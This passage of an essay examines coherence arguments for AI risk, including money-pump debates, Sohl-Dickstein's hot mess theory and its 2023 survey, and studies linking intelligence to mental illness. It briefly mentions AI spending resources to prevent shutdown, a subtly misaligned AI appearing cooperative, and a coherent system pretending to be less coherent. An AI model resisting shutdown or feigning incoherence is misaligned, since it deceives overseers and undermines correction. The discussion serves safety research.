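Shah thought Thornley's objection to completeness was right but not new, and offered a theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. It concerns an agent that puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other, and that would never pay more than it receives over a round trip. If this agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to return from 3 to 1. Otherwise someone could profit by taking it through all three moves.

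Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it proves only the absence of cycles, and an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility. Shah had also noted that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. By the end, they agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from "no dominated strategies" alone. Their remaining dispute was mostly about words. Shah thought it was unfair to fault people for omitting some of a theorem's assumptions from a plain-English summary.

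Yudkowsky was less conciliatory. He proposed to fill the gap in the Complete Class Theorem himself by proving transitivity and completeness. He used the familiar cyclic money pump for transitivity, and for completeness he argued that an agent with no preference between two goods wouldn't object to swapping them whenever this helped the trader. Thornley repeated his answer about cycles and added that an agent following the rule would object to the harmful swap. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something powerful that is incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well be pointing to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences.

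Another commenter gave a toy example of an agent that clearly wants fruit but has incomplete preferences. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of at least one. If the agent also follows Thornley's rule, nobody has shown how to exploit it.

The argument for transitivity proved harder to answer. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Its preferences are not transitive, though they contain no cycle. A commenter pointed out that the agent might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. An agent that knows about these offers in advance will avoid this loss by taking A at the start. Thornley has since become less convinced that advanced AI would know its future trades, and has allowed that in this case there may be reason to expect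 transitive preferences.

### Gustafsson's defence

The money pump with the egg and the album is weak because the agent can always decline. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson makes the same criticism and builds a stronger one. Suppose the agent holds the egg and will get up to four offers, with no more after it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
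4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Assume that a difference of a dollar or two isn't enough to make the agent prefer the egg to the album, or the album to the egg. At offer 4, the agent could then reasonably accept or refuse. If it refuses offer 3, it risks ending up with the album minus $1 and has no chance of getting anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again the agent could choose either. If it refuses offer 1, it risks ending up with the egg minus $2 and has no chance of getting anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. A cautious agent therefore pays the dollar at offer 1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

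Thornley's rule blocks this version too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't later pay $2, and one that has refused the album for free won't pay for it. The agent ends up with the egg or the album at no cost.

Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on the principle that only the options still open should affect what it is rational to choose. The rule violates this principle. Once the chance to keep the egg for $1 has gone, it is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson asks why the agent should care about it. An agent with *cyclic* preferences has no good answer, because sticking to a plan would eventually mean choosing something it likes less. But Thornley's agent uses the past only to break ties. Gustafsson would still object that having made a plan is no reason to follow it, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether that settles the matter for ties.

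Who is right may not matter for predicting AI, since a developer could build an agent that follows the rule whether or not philosophers approve. Gustafsson also counts a set of preferences as irrational if it would lead to exploitation in any possible situation, however unlikely, and says the argument isn't meant to show that avoiding cycles is useful. Someone forecasting what AI will be like needs to know how often such situations arise and how much the agent would lose in them. As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so an agent that escapes the argument for completeness escapes those as well.

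### Committees and contracts

Incomplete preferences also occur in markets that nobody can exploit. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth recalls hoping to treat financial markets as a single expected utility maximiser. Economists had already shown that this fails even for ideal markets from which nobody can extract free money. What such a market will accept can depend on how it reached its present state. In 2019 he had argued that an inexploitable system of this kind behaves like a committee of maximisers, each with a veto.

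Nate Soares disagreed with Wentworth in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023). In the dialogue, Wentworth's side says that competition punishes systems that others can drain of resources, but gives systems no comparable reason to avoid path dependence. Soares's side answers that path-dependent systems pass up free gains. Wentworth later agreed, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with an example about pizza.

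John and David share a pizza and will get several chances to swap it for another, but either can veto a swap. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

They could do better with a contract. John agrees to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David agrees to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that their overall chance of getting anchovy stays the same. If 10 per cent of outcomes move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni, the net effect is to shift 10 per cent of outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni, which suits them both. Once the random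 draws have determined which swaps are allowed, the pair may have a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps of this kind have a reason to fill them, and will keep doing so until they are utility maximisers.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. It requires John and David to agree on which offers are likely. It also assumes, oddly, that the two think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this fits a system whose preferences are set in advance by a designer or a training process.

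Thornley replied that this argument fails whether or not the agent looks ahead. An agent that looks ahead can follow a broader rule, which forbids any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something the agent prefers. Such an agent would accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni, so it needs no contract. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Only an outside designer or training process would push it to change them.

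Even that pressure depends on which opportunities are common. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between A and B, and chooses A with probability *p*. Half the time, choosing B would have led on to an improved A. The other half, choosing A would have led on to an improved B. Its chance of missing an improvement is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. A designer who makes it always choose A, or always choose B, gains nothing. Completing its preferences helps only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

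Wentworth answered that real agents can look ahead and still not know which trades they will get, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley thought the broader rule could handle uncertainty, because the agent can treat an uncertain path as a gamble and compare it with its other options. The agent takes the gamble if it prefers it, and if it has a gap between the two, neither choice is worse by its own standards. The rule therefore works in principle, though a real agent may well misjudge the gambles.

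### What survives

The argument against cyclic preferences holds up best. It doesn't assume completeness, and it gives an agent that already cares about outcomes a reason to remove cycles that leave it worse off. This is enough to support the existence of the pressure Grace described, but not to show where it leads.

Thornley also concedes more than the slogan "there are no coherence theorems" suggests. Thornley thinks that if people try to build the most powerful agent they can without understanding it well, they may well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. But Thornley denies that money pumps will turn an agent into a maximiser if it doesn't start out as one.

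Gaps might be useful for safety because they differ from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between A and B will spend resources to switch from A to B once B improves slightly, but an agent with a gap may not spend resources to switch in either direction. Thornley hopes to use this to build AI that won't spend resources to prevent or hasten its own shutdown. One weakness of the plan, which Thornley acknowledges, is that an agent with a gap has no obvious reason to keep it, because filling the gap wouldn't lead the agent to choose anything it now likes less than an available alternative. Training might also fill the gap.

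A gap in an agent's preferences also doesn't make the agent harmless in other situations. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Thornley told him to imagine an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that couldn't rank some of its options.

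## The case that smarter minds are less coherent

In a March 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed that capability reduces coherence. Shah and Thornley deny that coherence follows from capability, but neither thinks that capability reduces it. Sohl-Dickstein argues that the usual catastrophe story depends on a "supercoherent" AI, one far more coherent than any person or human institution, and he gives several reasons to doubt that intelligence makes an AI that coherent.

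People are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet our goals conflict and change, and we constantly sabotage our own efforts. It isn't clear that cleverer people do this any less. The language models of 2023 were also incoherent. When one did something unexpected, it was usually something ill-conceived that a small change in the wording of the request could alter. It was almost never pursuing a clear rival goal.

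His more general reason is that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only for one fixed goal is a severe constraint, because everything a system does has to serve that goal, and this gets harder as the system becomes able to do more things. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, but a person can also cook, borrow money, start feuds and write novels, and can work against their own aims in doing any of these.

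Training a model to optimise a definite objective may not make it coherent because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, people then use the finished model for other things. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text, which has little to do with most of what people ask of it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, there is often no fixed objective even during training. The system may learn from outdated records of its own behaviour, and the part that chooses actions changes along with the part that judges them.

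The argument from complexity shows that coherence gets harder to achieve, but a smarter mind also has more ways to achieve it. Unlike a thermostat, for example, a person can keep a budget or a diary. Reasoning alone doesn't show which effect is larger, and Sohl-Dickstein tried to find out with an experiment.

### The 2023 survey

He recruited 14 volunteers, all of whom he knew personally. Each had a PhD or was working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. This gave 60 entities in all. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One of the intelligence raters had also drawn up the list of organisms.)

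The intelligence raters had to consider only capability, and to ignore how effectively an entity used it. The coherence raters received a single question in three phrasings:

- How well can a single fixed utility function explain the entity's behaviour?
- How well does the behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals?
- How far is the entity from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

For machine learning models, they were to consider how the model behaves in use, not during training.

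To limit bias, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order of the list for each rater. Nobody ranked both properties, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other.

When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. This was true among living things, among organisations and among machine learning models. But at the same level of intelligence, the raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living things. One explanation he suggests is that evolution keeps extra intelligence only when an animal puts it to good use, though he adds that evolution also produces wasteful traits such as the peacock's tail. Comparisons between groups are shaky, however. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than any individual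 person, reasoning that organisations are made of people.

The survey provides much less evidence about people than about the other groups. Sohl-Dickstein's chart of living things combines people with animals and plants. In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader looked at the people separately and found little support for the theory. The people ranged only from about average intelligence upwards, because the volunteer who chose them was uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid. Such a narrow range makes any trend hard to detect.

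The raters also agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the trend is still larger than the error bars, but he says the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the question measured. He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

Even the intelligence rankings were odd in places. Only two of the five raters ranked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as more intelligent than an oak tree.

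### What the raters were judging

The coherence question combines properties that don't always occur together. Suppose someone raises two children, runs a bakery and sings in a choir, and plans each week so that none of these gets in the way of the others. They do nothing that undermines their own aims, so they should score well on the third phrasing. But a rater who concentrated on the first phrasing might put them near the bottom, because no single aim explains what they do. A utility function can in principle include all three aims and the trade-offs between them, but it wouldn't be simple, and the raters may have been looking for something simple.

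Several commenters suspected this. One pointed out that simple behaviour is the easiest to describe as maximising something, since even a ball rolling downhill can be said to minimise its potential energy. Another asked readers to imagine an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it's thirsty, but it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. A third commenter objected to any measure on which an ant is more coherent than the Go program AlphaGo.

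These examples matter because the risk argument is about goal-directedness, and a rat is more goal-directed than a tree. Sohl-Dickstein's diagram places a thermostat at the extreme of high coherence and low intelligence, but a thermostat does badly as soon as someone opens a window. Some entities may therefore have ranked as highly coherent in the survey because they can do so little.

Observers may also mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein grants this and says that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things we can't explain. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter suggested that cleverer creatures live in more varied environments, which makes their behaviour look inconsistent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that amoebas live everywhere people do, and that ants occupy far more kinds of habitat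 than sloths. Gwern thought the difference lay in the behaviour itself. On this view, complex behaviour takes a lot of resources, and people have it because it gives them power over their surroundings.

The same mistake can also look worse in a cleverer creature. We call a person disorganised if they leave a window open with the heating on, but if a thermostat heats a room with an open window, we say it can't detect windows. The commenter who gave this example thought there might also be a real effect. A mind with more options finds it harder to pick the best one, so its usual performance may fall further behind its best as it gets cleverer.

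Some people who reject Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion still think the raters noticed something real. One of them, in a comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of later work on the theory, suggests that coherence can mean how well a mind's parts work together compared with how well they could. Google was probably more coherent in this sense when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. A student who learns some theorems superficially can likewise solve more problems, but hasn't yet connected the theorems to the rest of what they know.

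I find this the most plausible version of the theory.

A mind that keeps gaining abilities may always have some that it hasn't yet integrated. But it could also be getting better at organising many actions around one task, and the risk argument depends on that ability.

### Who got onto the lists

Another commenter thought the trend among organisations might come from how the volunteer chose them. People tend to think of well-known organisations, and both intelligence and coherence help an organisation become well known.

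Suppose there are nine organisations, each with a score of 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and for coherence, and that every combination occurs once. The two scores are then unrelated. Now suppose that only organisations with a total of at least 4 become famous. Six of them qualify:

| Intelligence | Coherence scores of the famous organisations | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
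| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Among the famous organisations, the more intelligent ones are less coherent on average, even though neither property affects the other. The same selection effect could distort the lists of famous people and well-known AI models. It explains the trend among animals and plants poorly, because a species such as the oak doesn't have to be well organised to come to mind.

### From the survey to future AI

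Even an accurate survey of existing minds might not predict what AI will be like. Jakub argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that the sample was too small, that the coherence ratings were probably inaccurate, and that the trend could break down in more intelligent systems. (Jakub's main objection, that an AI needn't be supercoherent to cause a catastrophe, concerns a separate question.) A reader replied that AI comes into being very differently from people and animals, so a trend among animals may not apply to AI.

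The difference might favour coherence for at least two reasons. One is commercial pressure, and a commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post thought that incoherent systems might lose out even in training. A second is that an AI might be able to improve its own coherence more easily than people could, because it was engineered. Another commenter noted that hormones constantly adjust people's motivations, and that evolved systems of this kind are hard to change. Both arguments are predictions, though, and the raters saw the opposite trend in the AI models of 2023.

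One critic went further and expected coherence to increase only at a fairly high level of intelligence, perhaps well above the human average, but admitted with some regret that no experiment at the time could test this. Sohl-Dickstein wrote the post partly to complain about ideas that can't be tested. He did his PhD in computational neuroscience when researchers could record from only a few neurons at once, and he recalls clever theories that contradicted one another but survived for years because nobody could disprove them.

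He therefore proposed less subjective tests. For AI, researchers could measure intelligence roughly by the computing power used in training, and coherence by whether performance holds up under small changes to a task. For animals, they could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or time, an animal uses on activities that don't directly help it survive or reproduce. They would have to decide whether courtship and play count as waste.

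Hägele and colleagues later presented the 2023 survey alongside their measurements of AI errors. They reversed the coherence ranking and relabelled it as a ranking of error-incoherence. But nobody had asked the raters whether an entity's errors vary from one attempt to the next, so the survey can't confirm a finding about that. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls it "unserious" to use the survey as a separate line of evidence.

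### How rare are goal-seekers?

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They say that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to some rule. Roughly speaking, a dynamical system picked at random would have no chance of optimising a fixed objective, though such systems exist. A language model counts as a dynamical system because each word it produces becomes part of the text that determines the next.

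The blog version of the paper, by Hägele and colleagues, adds that steady progress towards a goal often requires a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. A grid gives a simple illustration. If each dimension has ten positions, two dimensions give 100 states and ten dimensions give ten billion. To make steady progress, a system needs a suitable next step in every state. If half of the possible steps from each state lead closer to the goal, a rule chosen at random will get all 100 states right with a probability of

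(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³⁰.

The odds are far worse with ten billion states. Hägele and colleagues argue that this kind of difficulty grows for models as their abilities broaden.

Hägele and colleagues add that random deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. A system that notices when it is off course can do some of the correcting itself, so this point also depends on whether training produces such systems. They offer both points as motivation and don't test either mechanism.

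*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers the first point with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among all dynamical systems. Language models can do both because developers don't pick systems at random, but train them towards useful behaviour. In the grid example, one short rule (compare the present position with the goal and reduce the difference) gives a suitable step in all ten billion states.

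Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that this was his point. Almost every interesting property is rare in this sense, and developers usually have to work hard to produce each one. But then the pursuit of goals is rare in the same way as grammar, which language models mastered years ago. The argument shows that coherence won't appear without effort, and companies are already making that effort when they train AI to finish long and difficult tasks.

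Sohl-Dickstein answers that companies work hard to reduce errors overall, but make no meaningful effort to influence whether the remaining errors are random or consistent. He expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of whatever their developers trained them to achieve, and asks what their failures will look like when they fall short. This claim is narrower than the headline of his 2023 post, although a footnote there already described the theory in terms of bias and variance. A model could pursue its intended goal more reliably every year while a growing share of its remaining errors was random. It would fit the narrower claim, but most people would say that it was becoming more coherent.

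### A warning sign

In the 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein allowed that the trend might reverse. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, as people perhaps do when they set up organisations with a mission. He suggested that if intelligence and coherence start to rise together, we should worry more about AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

Someone would have to notice the change in time. Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with ours. Jakub doubts that incoherence is so easy to see and asks whether it was obvious in DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Jakub adds that a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

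The choice of measure also matters, because coherence as the 2023 raters understood it could keep falling as AI systems take on more varied work, even if they get steadily better at pursuing each goal they are given. A survey like the first one would then miss the warning sign.

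## Intelligence, creative achievement and mental illness

The belief that great intelligence makes a mind unstable is much older than the hot mess theory, and a 2018 survey by Karpinski and colleagues appeared to support that belief. They questioned 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an IQ test. The members reported higher rates of mental disorders and immune conditions, such as allergies, than the national averages. Some people took this as evidence for "hyperbrain theory", the idea that very clever people have nervous systems that can't properly relax.

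But the survey had no control group, and Mensa members may not be typical of clever people, as Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) point out in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*. Children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem with their behaviour. Adults may take one because they recognise themselves in a stereotype of gifted people. Members have also chosen to join a society for people with high scores.

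A small difference in who joins the society can greatly distort a survey of its members. Suppose 10,000 adults could pass the test, and 1,000 of them have an anxiety disorder. If 10 per cent of those with a disorder join, but only 4 per cent of the rest, the society gets 100 members with an anxiety disorder and 360 without. The rate among members would then be 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among all the adults who could pass.

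Beliefs about gifted children may have a similar origin. In a French survey of adults from a Facebook group about giftedness, 96 per cent said gifted children are more anxious than others. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023) describe the survey in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*. They reviewed the research and found no sign of this. One of the larger studies compared 584 children and teenagers who had IQs of at least 130 with 4,923 others, and the gifted group was less anxious. Depression was no more common among gifted children either.

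### Whole populations

Researchers can avoid most of this bias if a country tests nearly everyone. Norway used to do this for young men, who had to be assessed for military service. In *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025) studied 272,351 men born in the 1970s, about 96 per cent of those eligible. Most had taken the army's ability tests at around 18, which the army scored in nine bands. The researchers then checked which men had been diagnosed with a mental disorder by a general practitioner or emergency doctor between the ages of 36 and 40.

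In the lowest band 30 per cent did, compared with 10 per cent in the highest. The risk fell at every step, with no upturn among the cleverest men. (The diagnoses included sleep disturbance and alcohol and drug abuse, which helps explain why almost a fifth of all the men had one.)

Nordmo and colleagues summarise the trend as an odds ratio of 0.84 per band. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30 per cent risk means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Moving from the lowest band to the highest takes eight steps, and

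0.43 × 0.84⁸ ≈ 0.11,

which corresponds to a risk of just under 10 per cent.

Nordmo and colleagues compared brothers to check whether clever men are diagnosed less often because their families protect them from mental illness in other ways. Among 87,583 men who had at least one full brother in the data, the brother with the higher score was less likely to have a diagnosis. After allowing for education, the odds ratio was 0.90 per band among brothers and 0.88 among all the men, so upbringing explains little of the difference. But full brothers share only about half of their genetic variation, and some genes might affect both ability and mental health. An early mental health problem could also lower a teenager's score.

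Doctors can diagnose only the people who come to see them, and Nordmo and colleagues couldn't rule out that more intelligent men go less often. This probably isn't the main explanation for the trend, because the trend was also steep for conditions that are hard to hide from a doctor. The odds ratio per band was 0.79 for schizophrenia and 0.71 for suicide attempts.

Williams and colleagues studied the same question in the UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers who joined when they were between 40 and 69. They estimated each person's general intelligence, or *g*, the common factor behind scores on different cognitive tests. The 16,137 people in their high group scored at least two standard deviations above the British average, an IQ of 130 or more. (About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The comparison group contained 236,273 people within two standard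 deviations of the average.

The high group had lower odds of general anxiety (odds ratio 0.69) and post-traumatic stress disorder (odds ratio 0.67). If 10 per cent of the comparison group had general anxiety, a ratio of 0.69 would mean that about 7 per cent of the high group had it. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference in any other mental disorder, but they had too few cases of some, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, to say much about them.

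Part of the Mensa result did hold up. The high-intelligence group had more eczema and some other allergies, though not more asthma or hay fever. They were also much more likely to be short-sighted.

The volunteers in both groups were healthier and better off than the population as a whole, but the high-intelligence group had experienced fewer traumas. Their odds of having suffered childhood abuse, for instance, were 38 per cent lower. People who have had fewer traumas will have less post-traumatic stress whatever their intelligence.

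Both of these studies measured ability directly, but school grades show a similar pattern. *School achievement in adolescence and the risk of mental disorders* covers 1,070,880 people born in Finland between 1980 and 2000. Those with better grades had a lower risk of every kind of disorder examined except eating disorders. People whose grades were more than two standard deviations below average had a 39.6 per cent risk of a later diagnosis.

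### Bipolar disorder

Bipolar disorder is the main exception. People with the condition have episodes of mania, or of a milder form called hypomania, and usually episodes of depression. In Norway, the odds of having the diagnosis that covers it fell slightly as ability rose, with an odds ratio of 0.94 per ability band. This trend was much weaker than the one for most other disorders, and Nordmo and colleagues describe the relation as noisy.

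The best evidence linking *high* ability to mental illness comes from Sweden. In *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder*, MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues (2010) followed more than 700,000 pupils who finished compulsory school between 1988 and 1997. During follow-up, which averaged nine and a half years, 280 of them went into hospital with bipolar disorder. The table leaves out two of the 280 because their grades were missing.

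| School grades, in standard deviations from average | Pupils | Cases | Cases per 10,000 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 below | 20,517 | 13 | 6.3 |
| 1 to 2 below | 104,707 | 37 | 3.5 |
| Within 1 | 461,628 | 160 | 3.5 |
| 1 to 2 above | 115,981 | 56 | 4.8 |
| More than 2 above | 9,427 | 12 | 12.7 |

Pupils with excellent grades had 3.8 times the risk of those with average grades, or 3.3 times after adjustment for factors such as parents' education. People often quote this as a "fourfold risk". It amounts to about 9 extra cases per 10,000 pupils. The top group had 12 cases and would have had 3 at the rate found among pupils with average grades, so the finding depends on about nine people.

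MacCabe and colleagues found the increase only in boys, but too few girls with excellent grades became ill to tell whether the sexes really differ. The estimated risk for these girls was slightly below average, but the upper end of its margin of error was six times the average.

The illness may also have come before the grades. People with hypomania can have extraordinary stamina and concentration, so a teenager with early bipolar disorder might do unusually well in exams. MacCabe and colleagues had left out anyone who went into hospital before the exams or within a year of them. When they extended this gap to two years, the risk was still about three times the average. With a three-year gap it fell to 1.35 times, with a margin of error from less than half the average risk to more than four times it. But the longer gap removed nearly a third of the cases, so the drop could be due to chance.

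Grades also reflect more than intelligence. Another large study found that IQ at 11 explains 50 to 60 per cent of the variation in exam results at 16, so diligence, energy and social skill could also matter a good deal. The pattern across subjects suggests that something besides intelligence contributed to the Swedish result. Pupils with top grades in Swedish or music had almost twice the usual risk of bipolar disorder, while those with top grades in physics had hardly any increase and those with top grades in sport had less than half the usual risk.

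A few smaller studies measured IQ itself. In a group of about 1,000 children from Dunedin, New Zealand, those who later developed mania had higher childhood IQs than the others, but there were only eight of them, and the researchers called for a larger study. *Longitudinal Associations Between Cognitive Deficits in Childhood and Psychopathological Symptoms in Adolescence* (Morales-Muñoz, Upthegrove and colleagues, 2021) found that children in Britain with better working memory at 10 had fewer symptoms of hypomania in their early twenties.

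The larger study, *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?* (Gale, Batty and colleagues, 2013), used IQ tests from the Swedish military. It followed 1,049,607 men for an average of 22.6 years after they took the test at about 18. Of these, 3,174, or about 30 in 10,000, were hospitalized with bipolar disorder. The risk fell steadily as IQ rose, the opposite of what the school grades suggested.

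Gale and colleagues had predicted that any extra risk for clever men would appear only in "pure" bipolar disorder, where the patient has no other psychiatric diagnosis. The risk of this form was 56 per cent above average in the lowest IQ band, 24 per cent above average in the highest, and 60 per cent above average for men with the highest verbal ability. But only 817 of the million men had this form, or about 8 in 10,000, so an increase of 24 per cent would add about two cases per 10,000 men.

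Even this small increase may come from counting only men who had bipolar disorder and no other diagnosis. Clever men have fewer mental disorders of other kinds, so when one of them has bipolar disorder, it is more likely to be his only diagnosis. Suppose, as an invented example, that 32 of every 10,000 men of average intelligence have bipolar disorder, and that three quarters of them also have another disorder. This leaves 8 with bipolar disorder alone. If 25 of every 10,000 very clever men have bipolar disorder, and 60 per cent of them also have another disorder, 10 have bipolar disorder alone. That is 25 per cent more than among average men, even though bipolar disorder as a whole is rarer among the very clever. The rise at the top therefore doesn't have to mean that intelligence increases anyone's risk.

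IQ is a poor predictor of who will develop bipolar disorder. Gale and colleagues' results imply that if one of two men was hospitalised with the disorder, guessing that it was the one with the lower IQ score would be right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The children of bipolar parents don't appear to be cleverer than average, as they should be if the same genes raised both intelligence and the risk of bipolar disorder. Klimes-Dougan, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Intellectual Functioning in Offspring of Parents with Bipolar Disorder*, found 16 studies that measured these children's overall IQ. Twelve reported no significant difference from other children, and three reported lower scores. The remaining study reported higher scores, but it had no control group and left out children with IQs below 70.

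The evidence against a general link between high intelligence and bipolar disorder is stronger than the evidence for one, because Gale and colleagues measured IQ directly and had over ten times as many cases as MacCabe and colleagues. There could still be an effect among people who fall ill young or have exceptional verbal ability, but it would affect very few people.

### Creative work

The old idea of the mad genius was about great poets and composers as much as about intelligence. Creative achievement differs from capability, since a brilliant novelist may be bad at most other kinds of problem. But instability might help a mind most in creative work.

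The best-known evidence linking creativity to mental illness is weak. In 1987 Andreasen reported that 80 per cent of a group of creative writers had suffered from a mood disorder, compared with 30 per cent of non-writers. Jamison and Ludwig later wrote influential books about mental illness among poets, artists and other famous people. *The Manic Idea Creator?* (Forthmann, Kaczykowski and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main criticisms of this work. Most of the studies had no control group and relied on people's own accounts of their mental health, and some of the researchers had personal connections to the people they studied.

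National registers avoid these problems, but they have to use a person's job as a stand-in for creativity. Kyaga and colleagues did this in Sweden in 2011 and 2013. *Schizophrenia and Bipolar Illness in the Relatives of University Scientists* (Parnas, Sandsten and colleagues, 2019) summarises both studies. In the first, people with bipolar disorder were more likely than others to work in scientific and artistic professions, as were the healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. In the second, people in creative professions had higher rates of bipolar disorder than others but not of other mental illnesses, except that writers also had higher rates of schizophrenia and depression.

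Danish registers gave a different result for bipolar disorder. *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations* (Biasi, Dahl and Moser, 2024) used records of the diagnoses and jobs of 2.5 million people. About 15 in 1,000 people in the Danish labour force had a creative job, compared with 12 in 1,000 people with bipolar disorder. Those with the disorder were less likely to be academics, architects or writers, but 50 per cent more likely to be musicians or composers (about 9 in 10,000, compared with 6).

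The Swedish and Danish findings also differ on particular professions. Swedes with bipolar disorder were more likely than other people to be writers, but not more likely to be musicians, and the reverse was true for Danes. One reason may be that the first Swedish study covered only people who had been in hospital, while the Danish one included milder cases. But an effect that appears for writers in one country and for musicians in its neighbour may be partly chance.

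The finding about siblings holds up better. In Denmark, healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder were 11 per cent more likely than average to have a creative job. Some of them may have inherited a mild form of the trait, which helps them think in unusual ways without making them ill.

Siblings also share their parents' money, but Biasi and colleagues found that family wealth accounts for at most 8 per cent of the link between bipolar disorder and creative work. Wealth could contribute because Danes from the richest tenth of families were seven times as likely to have creative jobs as those from the poorest tenth, and rich families may also find it easier to get a diagnosis for a child who is ill. In a study of 86,000 Icelanders, the genetic risk identified so far for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in who had a creative profession.

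Parnas and colleagues studied about 11,800 tenured academics at three Danish universities. The academics' odds of having a psychiatric diagnosis were 56 per cent lower than those of other Danes of the same age and sex from the same area. Their odds were 83 per cent lower for schizophrenia and 57 per cent lower for bipolar disorder. But compared with the relatives of other Danes, the academics' siblings, children, nieces and nephews had a higher risk of schizophrenia, and the academics' parents, grandparents, nieces and nephews had a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

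Parnas and colleagues think an academic career is probably too demanding for many people who have been seriously ill, so the low rate of illness among academics may partly reflect who gets the job and keeps it. The higher rates among academics' relatives come from a comparison with other people who had the same level of education. Academics tend to come from well-educated families, and education goes with better mental health, so these relatives may have more illness than their education would predict but no more than the general population. Parnas and colleagues also concede that tenure may reward networking and a long list of publications more than original thought.

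Tests of creative thinking avoid the problem of using jobs to measure creativity. In a typical test of divergent thinking, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as a brick, and are scored on how many uses they list or how original these are. Forthmann and colleagues combined 13 studies that compared scores on such tests with bipolar disorder or milder bipolar traits. Across 1,857 people, those with the disorder or traits scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on average. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the disorder or traits would have the higher score about 53 per cent of the time.

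Most of even this small effect came from people with mild traits who weren't patients. In the studies that compared patients with healthy people, there was no significant difference. Mood mattered much more than the diagnosis, since people in a depressive episode scored half a standard deviation *below* healthy people. (All the results for depressed patients came from a single study.)

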